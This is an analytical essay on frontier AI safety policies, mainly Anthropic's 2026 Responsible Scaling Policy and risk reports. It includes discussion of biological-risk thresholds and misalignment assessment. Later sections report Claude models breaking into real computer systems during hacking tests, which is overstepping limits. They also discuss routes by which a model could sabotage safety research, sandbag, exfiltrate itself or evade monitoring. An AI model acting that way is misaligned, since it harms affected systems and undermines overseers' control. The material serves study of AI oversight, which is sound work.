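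Within about ten weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Only Anthropic's policy required the company to assume the worst unless it could show otherwise. All three companies had similar evidence and had safeguards ready, which seems to have mattered more than the differences between their written rules.

### What happened to the alerts in 2026

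The weapons alert did not lead to a finding that a model had reached the critical level. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that this had not yet happened (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). King said that if a model did reach a critical level and the company lacked appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching".

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger the cyber alert, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro later triggered it too. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but was still between the alert and the critical level, according to its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

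It is odd that four models in a row passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, because the gap between the two is supposed to be marginal. Perhaps the gap was larger than "marginal" suggests, or the company may have become more demanding about what counts as reaching the critical level. It also revised its definitions in September 2025, which makes the models harder to compare. Whatever the reason, an alert that every new model triggers no longer helps the company tell which one needs urgent attention.

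Google launched its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that selected cyber defenders would get it first. Under version 3.1 of the framework, the company may skip the full capability assessment for a small, low-risk release like this if an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Google can therefore accept the risk of releasing a model to a few known users before anyone has settled whether it is safe for the public.

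Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers critical and tracked levels separately for weapons and for loss of control. The company found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it with people still involved. The weapons assessment considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. If it did, its scores would make the safety margin look larger than it was.

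### How large a margin should be

A company can set a safety margin without knowing the probability that a model is dangerous, as long as it knows how far wrong its measurements could be. It can then act while those measurements are still at least that far below the dangerous level.

Suppose a company measures the share of steps in a difficult laboratory procedure that novices complete with a model's help, and it believes serious danger starts at 60%. Scores rise by at most 15 percentage points between tests. The test may also understate the model's abilities by up to 10 points, because attackers may get more out of the model than testers do. The company should therefore set its alert at 60 − 15 − 10 = 35%. A model that scores just under 35% might really be just under 45%, and it could then reach just under 60% before the next test.

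The alert level changes quickly if the company is less sure of these figures.

| Danger believed to start at | Largest growth between tests | Largest understatement | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 points | 10 points | 35% |
| 60% | 25 points | 10 points | 25% |
| 60% | 25 points | 20 points | 15% |
| 45% | 15 points | 10 points | 20% |

If novices with only the internet already complete 20% of the steps, the last two alert levels are useless, because even a model that gave no help would trigger them. A larger margin then amounts to requiring safeguards on every model, which the company could do without testing.

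The company also has to know how sharply the risk rises. If the risk doubles with every 10 points, overshooting the dangerous level by 5 points increases the risk by about 41%. If it grows tenfold with every 5 points, the same overshoot makes the risk ten times as large. A small overshoot may be tolerable in the first case, but in the second the company should leave a much wider margin.

Companies have some evidence of how much abilities improve between models, although future jumps could be larger than past ones. Deep Think scored 60.7% on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models performed about equally well on a set of AI research tasks. A safety margin wide enough for one ability may therefore be too narrow for another.

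It is harder to know how much the tests understate a model's abilities. If testers draw out more ability with further effort, they learn that the earlier result was too low, but if they fail, someone more skilled might still succeed.

There is almost no evidence on how sharply danger rises with a model's test score, because nobody can responsibly find out at which score biological attacks begin. A safety margin is good protection against errors in measuring a model, but the company still has to use its judgement to set the level from which it measures the margin.

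### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once set a numerical safety margin, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023). It measured the margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

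The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. But this left a factor of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for everything else. If the tests missed abilities equivalent to a doubling of effective compute, a model could be up to 4 × 2 = 8 times beyond the intended trigger before the tests detected it, which is more than the buffer allowed.

Measuring the buffer in effective compute was also a problem, because effective compute describes a model's general progress, and a dangerous skill might appear suddenly or depend on a later stage of training. Google tested Deep Think separately because it differed so much from other Gemini 2.5 models, and it attributed the model's abilities partly to new reinforcement learning techniques and parallel thinking. A buffer based mainly on the size of the initial training run could have missed a jump in ability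 that came from these techniques.

Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because evaluation methods were not good enough to justify a precise buffer. It relied instead on making an affirmative case, which it was later unable to do for Claude Opus 4. The change was more honest about what the company knew, and it let Anthropic use a wider margin when a particular test was unreliable.

The change also made the policy harder to enforce. If a company promises a sixfold buffer and tests at fourfold intervals, someone with access to its records can check whether it kept its word. In the same October 2024 update, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It could only have noticed this because the old policy had a fixed schedule. No one could similarly check whether Google DeepMind had kept a promise to set its alerts "marginally earlier". A company could keep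 a fixed number as a minimum, say openly that it is a guess, and widen the margin when the evidence is poor.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used numbers for a different purpose. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made release conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

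These limits are easy to check, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a refusal policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, made the model answer far fewer harmful queries. A developer could therefore meet the first limit by changing a paragraph of instructions, without changing the model's underlying abilities.

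The choice of benchmark also matters. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out multi-step harmful tasks, the model had answer rates of 8% and 10% in two configurations. Both would exceed a limit of 1 in 20, but xAI applied that limit to a specific set of restricted queries, while AgentHarm covers many kinds of crime.

Small samples add doubt even on the right benchmark. If a model answers 2 of 100 restricted queries, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true rate could be above the 5% limit even though the measured rate is below it. To add a safety margin, a company could require the top of the interval to be below 5%.

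Even if a company knew a rate exactly, it would still know little about the probability of harm. An attacker might need answers to five questions, each of which the model answers 5% of the time. With one try per question, the attacker has about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting all five. With 14 tries per question the chance is about 1 in 28, and with 50 it is about 2 in 3. This assumes each try is independent. If the model always refuses the same questions, trying again doesn't help. A company that monitors its users may also ban the attacker long before the fiftieth try.

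The answer rate doesn't measure the number of attackers, the usefulness of the answers or the difficulty of the laboratory work, all of which also affect the risk. A strong model that answers 4% of restricted queries with accurate, complete instructions would pass xAI's limit, although it might be far more dangerous than a much weaker model that fails by answering 20% of them with textbook generalities.

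## Anthropic's 2026 policy: weighing uncertain risks against benefits

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it instead publishes regular assessments of how dangerous its models are and explains why it believes their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic revised the policy in April, May and July. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, appears to be the latest.

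### From safety levels to a "strong argument"

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to have stronger safeguards in place when a model reached a capability threshold. For each threshold, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own and what it recommends for every frontier developer. The table summarizes the entries for chemical and biological weapons.

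| Model ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security against theft |

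Two more thresholds cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer on the list. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic did not explain the removal.

The "strong argument" resembles the affirmative case that Anthropic tried to make for Claude Opus 4, because both put the burden of proof on the developer. But the strong argument is now a recommendation. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for misalignment but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons.

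Anthropic prefers arguments to lists of controls because it cannot say in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually judge these arguments.

The company also writes two new documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public but non-binding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. The risk report appears every three to six months and covers all public models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. In it, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether and why the benefits justify that risk. As before, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the outside Long-Term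 Benefit Trust.

### The case against acting alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

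Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND study which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

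The collective-action argument treats rivals' progress as independent of what Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that the company's own work may speed up its rivals. Other developers can train on its models' outputs or infer its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic may therefore be responsible for part of the risk it attributes to competitors.

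Anthropic could not say whether faster progress makes the world safer or more dangerous overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. The company called these effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and treated them as a caveat to its conclusion that the risks were low.

### Absolute and marginal risk

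Anthropic assesses both marginal and absolute risk. In the February report, it used "absolute risk" to mean the danger if every developer had models and practices like its own, which is broader than the danger from its own systems.

An invented example shows why marginal risk and total risk both matter. Five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers who can use any of the five have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers use another and the chance is still 2%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, but if all five withdrew their models, the danger would disappear.

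Version 3.4 has some protection against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must also publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing further;
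- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, so people outside day-to-day management share responsibility. But the requirement applies only once Anthropic has rated the industry-wide risk as high, which gives managers who want to avoid the extra scrutiny a reason to rate it lower. In February, Anthropic rated every risk in its report "low" or "very low", so it did not need the extra approval.

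### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
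| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so neither promise to delay covers a model whose only dangerous ability is helping people make weapons.

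The table also omits the situation that most worries Anthropic in its collective-action argument, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Since version 3.1, the policy has made explicit that the company may pause in any circumstances. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it doesn't promise to.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it could not rule out a danger. Under the 2026 policy, uncertainty can instead mean that its promises to delay do not apply, because they require clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. OpenAI's clause on competitors is more cautious in this respect, because it requires firm evidence before OpenAI loosens its safeguards.

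### Where expected value enters

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic says that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages, meaning harm weighted by its probability, and sometimes reasons informally about which dangers are both likely and very damaging. It uses the results to help choose which dangers to cover in its reports. It also considers whether AI adds something that other technologies don't, whether history makes the scenario believable, and whether there would be early warning signs. If there would be few, it puts more emphasis on prevention.

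Expected value can help rank dangers even when nobody knows their probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *P* and would cause harm *H*. If sabotage by an AI model raises the probability by half, to 1.5*P*, the additional expected harm is 0.5*PH*, which is half the original expected harm whatever *P* is. Anthropic used this reasoning to argue that sabotage matters nearly as much as the catastrophes it could make more likely.

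Deciding whether to continue developing AI is harder because the company must compare expected harm with benefits. In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that the risks were low and that continuing kept the company in a position to do useful things. Its examples of useful things included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, scientific tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in four weeks, safety methods that other developers had adopted, and advice to policymakers. It did not estimate the total value of these benefits or the probability of the harms.

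Most of the listed benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company, not from any particular model. The same list could support almost any release that kept the company competitive. It would be little help in choosing between releasing a model now, releasing it with stronger safeguards, and waiting six months, which is the kind of choice a safety policy is supposed to guide. Anthropic says there are limits to what it would do to preserve its position, and that it may discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rise.

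### Novel chemical and biological weapons

The most uncertain danger in the February report was a new chemical or biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic was mainly concerned about moderately well-resourced weapons programmes, and cited a US State Department report as evidence that secret programmes exist. An AI model could help such a programme much as a team of world-class experts would, by suggesting ideas and improving designs.

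For a catastrophe of this kind to happen, a group would have to try to build such a weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still prioritised the risk because the damage could be enormous, defences are hard to build, and there might be no warning. This is expected-value reasoning with a precautionary element, although the February report had no figures for the individual steps.

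The tests of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, gave mixed results.

| Test | Standard for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on creative biology, using harmless agents | People with PhDs scored 0.14 | 0.603 |
| Six computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper threshold | Above the lower threshold on all six and the upper on three |
| Difficult problems in analysing biological data | Human baseline of 0.573 | 0.615 |
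| Plans by PhD-level experts, working with the model, to reconstruct a difficult virus | An average of 1.8 or more critical failures rules the danger out | 5.6 critical failures |
| Reports by PhD-level experts on novel biological workflows | Specialists' judgement | Some worried some specialists, but none worried them all |
| Two days of conversations with specialists | Specialists' judgement | Faster and broader research, but no consistent originality |

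The model did well on self-contained problems at a computer, but people who used it for long, difficult plans still made serious mistakes. The virus-reconstruction trial gave the clearest reassurance, with about three times as many critical failures as the rule-out threshold required. However, rebuilding a known virus is different from designing a new weapon. Anthropic also had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most to a weapons programme, so it could not say how much weight to give each test.

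Anthropic rated the risk as "low" with "substantial uncertainty", in both marginal and absolute terms. The company based this rating on the model's limited abilities, since it had not yet extended its strongest safeguards to all the uses that might matter for novel weapons. It had removed some training data to weaken dangerous abilities, but thought a sophisticated thief might be able to undo this. Its security standard did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company, although some of the weapons programmes it was worried about could have state backing.

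#### Would stronger safeguards be worth it?

Blocking every request that could help with a novel weapon would also block a lot of ordinary biology. Anthropic warned that this could slow beneficial research, and said it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would benefit society on balance. For Claude Opus 4, it had expected imperfect safeguards but had not questioned whether the required level of protection was worthwhile.

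The doubt is reasonable, because these safeguards would affect many more legitimate users than the narrow filters on Opus 4. But if Anthropic cannot reliably estimate the probability of the catastrophe, it cannot show that the lost research outweighs the protection. The result of a cost-benefit test then depends heavily on whether the company gives more weight to harms it can observe, such as frustrated scientists, or to a disaster that has never happened.

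Anthropic later chose caution in practice when it launched Claude Fable 5 with very broad restrictions on biology questions. It did not publish an estimate of the harm these restrictions prevented.

### The threshold change of May 2026

Under Anthropic's February policy, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Version 3.3, from 26 May, replaced this with the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model now meets the threshold if it would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It compares the team's prospects with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023.

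This definition of dangerous help is narrower. A model that made a team of experts twice as fast might have reached the old threshold, but it would not reach the new one if the team still needed the specialist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that scenario. The new threshold is stricter in another respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one required damage "far beyond" it.

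Anthropic said that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is more specific, which should make it easier to test. But the change came as it was becoming harder to judge whether models crossed the threshold. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic decided that the model and its sister model, Mythos 5, were below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

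Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that this finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. Such tests may be closer to what a weapons team would do, but they are slow to repeat for each new model.

### A range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, kept the novel-weapons rating at "low" with substantial uncertainty, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This time the company also put numbers on the steps to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz summarises them as follows:

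- Each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of attempting such a weapon.
- Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is used or escapes.

Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends. The difference would fit an assumption of about ten threat actors, although Mowshowitz gives no number and asks how many there are.

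The top of the range, a 1 in 50 chance per decade, is 400 times the bottom, 1 in 20,000, so the expected damage also differs by a factor of 400. Anthropic thinks a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If we take that figure as $200 billion for illustration, one such event would cause $20 trillion in damage. Anthropic expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage, or at least $200 trillion. A 1 in 50 chance per decade is about 0.2% a year, so the expected damage is at least $400 billion a year. At 1 in 20,000 per decade, it is at least $1 billion a year.

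Only part of that damage would be attributable to Anthropic. If its models raised the probability by a tenth, they would add between $100 million and $40 billion a year in expected damage. If stronger safeguards would prevent all of this added damage but cost $5 billion a year in lost research, they would be worth the cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Breakeven analysis therefore cannot settle the choice.

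Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low. If secret weapons programmes already exist, as Anthropic believes, then a 1–10% chance of an attempt by each actor looks low. The chance of success should also rise with the help that AI gives, and accidents involving dangerous pathogens have happened before. Mowshowitz adds that even 2% per decade makes this an extremely important risk to contain. These objections are plausible, but they are also judgements and do not narrow the range much.

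Another weakness of the ratings is that "low" has no published numerical definition. Readers cannot tell how much the probability would have to rise before Anthropic called the risk "medium", or whether "low" means the same thing for weapons as for misalignment, which the company also rated "low" in August.

Anthropic had also overestimated its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on some traffic from outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that roughly 50,000 people were involved. After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It worried most that there might be similar gaps it had not found. An ordinary engineering mistake can therefore make an estimate of a model's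 danger wrong, even if the tests of the model are sound.

### The dropped pause commitment

Version 2.2 of the policy opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the language in Version 3, and some critics accused it of breaking a promise.

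The old promise had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version of the policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

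The exception weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned an unconditional promise, but it doesn't make the two policies equivalent. Anthropic used to start from strong requirements that it could relax because of a competitor, whereas it now starts from weaker requirements and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic said the race it feared had not yet begun, so it could have kept the old rule until the race began.

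Anthropic replies that it wanted to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher levels. This has some merit, because a company that waits until a model is ready for release will find it harder to change its rules honestly. Williams and Freund also point out that keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They first reacted negatively to version 3 but came to prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

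Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a clear promise to pause invites public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies deployment anyway may attract less attention. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have helped with the collective action problem. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like the risk reports.

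Even if Anthropic could not promise to pause alone, it could have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, and board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In its February report, Anthropic pointed to its support for California's law on frontier AI and its advice to policymakers, but Williams and Freund think it has done less than its own reasoning calls for.

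### A company judging its own case

Anthropic estimates the risks, values the benefits and decides whether the balance favours its own business. In August it again concluded that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. Mowshowitz finds some merit in the benefits Anthropic listed, including its safety research and support for legislation, but says the company "cannot be objective" about them.

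Anthropic addresses this mostly through transparency. It shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns, and discloses when it has removed material from the public version. In the August report, it also included several embarrassing failures that it did not have to reveal. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, now considers them valuable. Disclosure lets outsiders find weak arguments and missing numbers, but they cannot check facts that the company has left out or failed to discover.

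Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot properly assess the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment.

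An early outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, but it did not request one for the August report.

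## Misalignment at Anthropic: a risk rating raised because of uncertainty

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The Next Web reports that the company attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These incidents had made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning.

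The rating comes from the same risk report in which Anthropic gave figures for novel weapons but none for misalignment. The assessment focuses on Anthropic's two most capable models as of 15 July, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall.

### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic applies the word "misaligned" to individual computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The computation does not have to be observable, so scheming counts even when the resulting answer looks harmless.

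The danger that Anthropic assesses is a model with wide access inside an organisation tampering with its systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report lists eight routes:

- putting less than full effort into safety research in general;
- sabotaging particular safety projects;
- hiding code that would help future misaligned models;
- poisoning the training data of future models;
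- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
- running inside the company without authorisation for a long time;
- undermining research at other AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

The assessment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz thinks this makes it too narrow, because most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing their task.

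### The formula

Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards would fail to prevent. It divides this total into harm through the eight routes, harm through any other route, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately engineered. It then splits the harm through the eight routes by type of misalignment:

Risk through the eight routes = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

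Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. Each of the three terms is a product:

Risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

In an invented example, a problem has a 10% chance of occurring and would do 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards prevent 95% of that harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 5 units. Anthropic used words instead of numbers in this formula.

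| Type | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | One rating for probability and harm together: low | See previous column | Low |

Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity", meaning that it is true by definition and doesn't show how large the risk is. The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it seems. Mowshowitz points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, which might be more dangerous than misbehaviour that appears everywhere.

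### Data and judgement

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without getting caught. The claim is based on tests in which the models were poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. But a model that was good at these things might hide its ability during the tests. Mowshowitz accepts that the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic lists the possibility that it is wrong among the assessment's main limitations, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

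The "very low" probability of unknown pervasive misalignment combines four arguments:

1. Earlier models with similar training showed nothing of the kind, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
2. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the results were easy to notice, which makes it "somewhat unlikely" that such a problem went unseen. Anthropic became less confident of this after the Hugging Face incident.
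3. It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced such misalignment.
4. It is "unlikely" given the results of the company's alignment tests.

Several moderately reassuring arguments can together be very reassuring, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose each of four checks has a one-in-three chance of missing severe misalignment. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is one in 81. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can fool every check, the overall chance of missing it is about one in nine, and a fifth check of the same kind would barely reduce it. Strong covert capabilities would be a shared weakness of this kind, since the first argument depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in its earlier models.

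The argument that safeguards would limit the harm combines data on how well monitoring works with assumptions about how a misaligned model would behave. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause reversible harm inside the company, that many of these would be monitored, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. If monitoring caught only one attempt in ten and the model needed 50, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.5%. This figure is again correct only if the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If monitoring has a blind spot for this kind of attempt, it could miss all 50. Mowshowitz adds that staff would have to distinguish the dangerous behaviour from the lesser misbehaviour they already see and tolerate.

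The reasoning is weaker for irreversible harms, since a model trying to copy itself out of the company would need to succeed only once. Anthropic still considers mitigation likely, but Mowshowitz is unconvinced. For pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, the company claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz rejects even that, because safeguards are unlikely to have stopped a problem that nobody detected.

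The remaining two claims rest almost entirely on judgement. Anthropic argues that engineered misalignment is a low risk because it would be hard to insert undetected and few people would have a motive. It also argues that its list of eight routes is sufficient, having tried to think of others. Mowshowitz objects that a company has usually prepared for the dangers on its own list, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle one it had not thought of.

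### The break-ins

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the risk report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. The company had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave them access. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts when it published its rating.

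Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later experiment, researchers edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise. That supports the "low" rating for harm from known misalignment, at least for catastrophic harm, but it is less reassuring about what a model might do if given a more dangerous task.

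The incidents also showed how long misbehaviour could go unnoticed. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic found the first three only in a retrospective search prompted by events at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

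These records came from tests, and Anthropic may monitor its internal use of models more closely. But the argument for a small unmitigated share depends on noticing misbehaviour in time to stop it, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why a very small estimated probability deserves suspicion. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. A fuller estimate has two terms:

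P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

As an invented example, suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.0001, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 0.01. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, about six times the original estimate. About 84% of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

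Refining the original calculation therefore lowers the total only slightly. Cutting the first estimate tenfold, to 0.00001, would reduce the total only to about 0.0005, whereas a thorough review that cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about 0.0002.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as a test case. Some people had feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If only one in a million arguments of this quality is flawed, and the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed is one in a million, the total is about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

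The risk if the argument is flawed is hard to estimate, because a failed argument for safety does not show that something is dangerous. If the true risk in that case were also 0.0001, the total in the first example would not change, while a critic who chose 0.5 would get a total of about 0.025. The formula shows that confidence in the argument matters, but it does not determine the risk if the argument is flawed.

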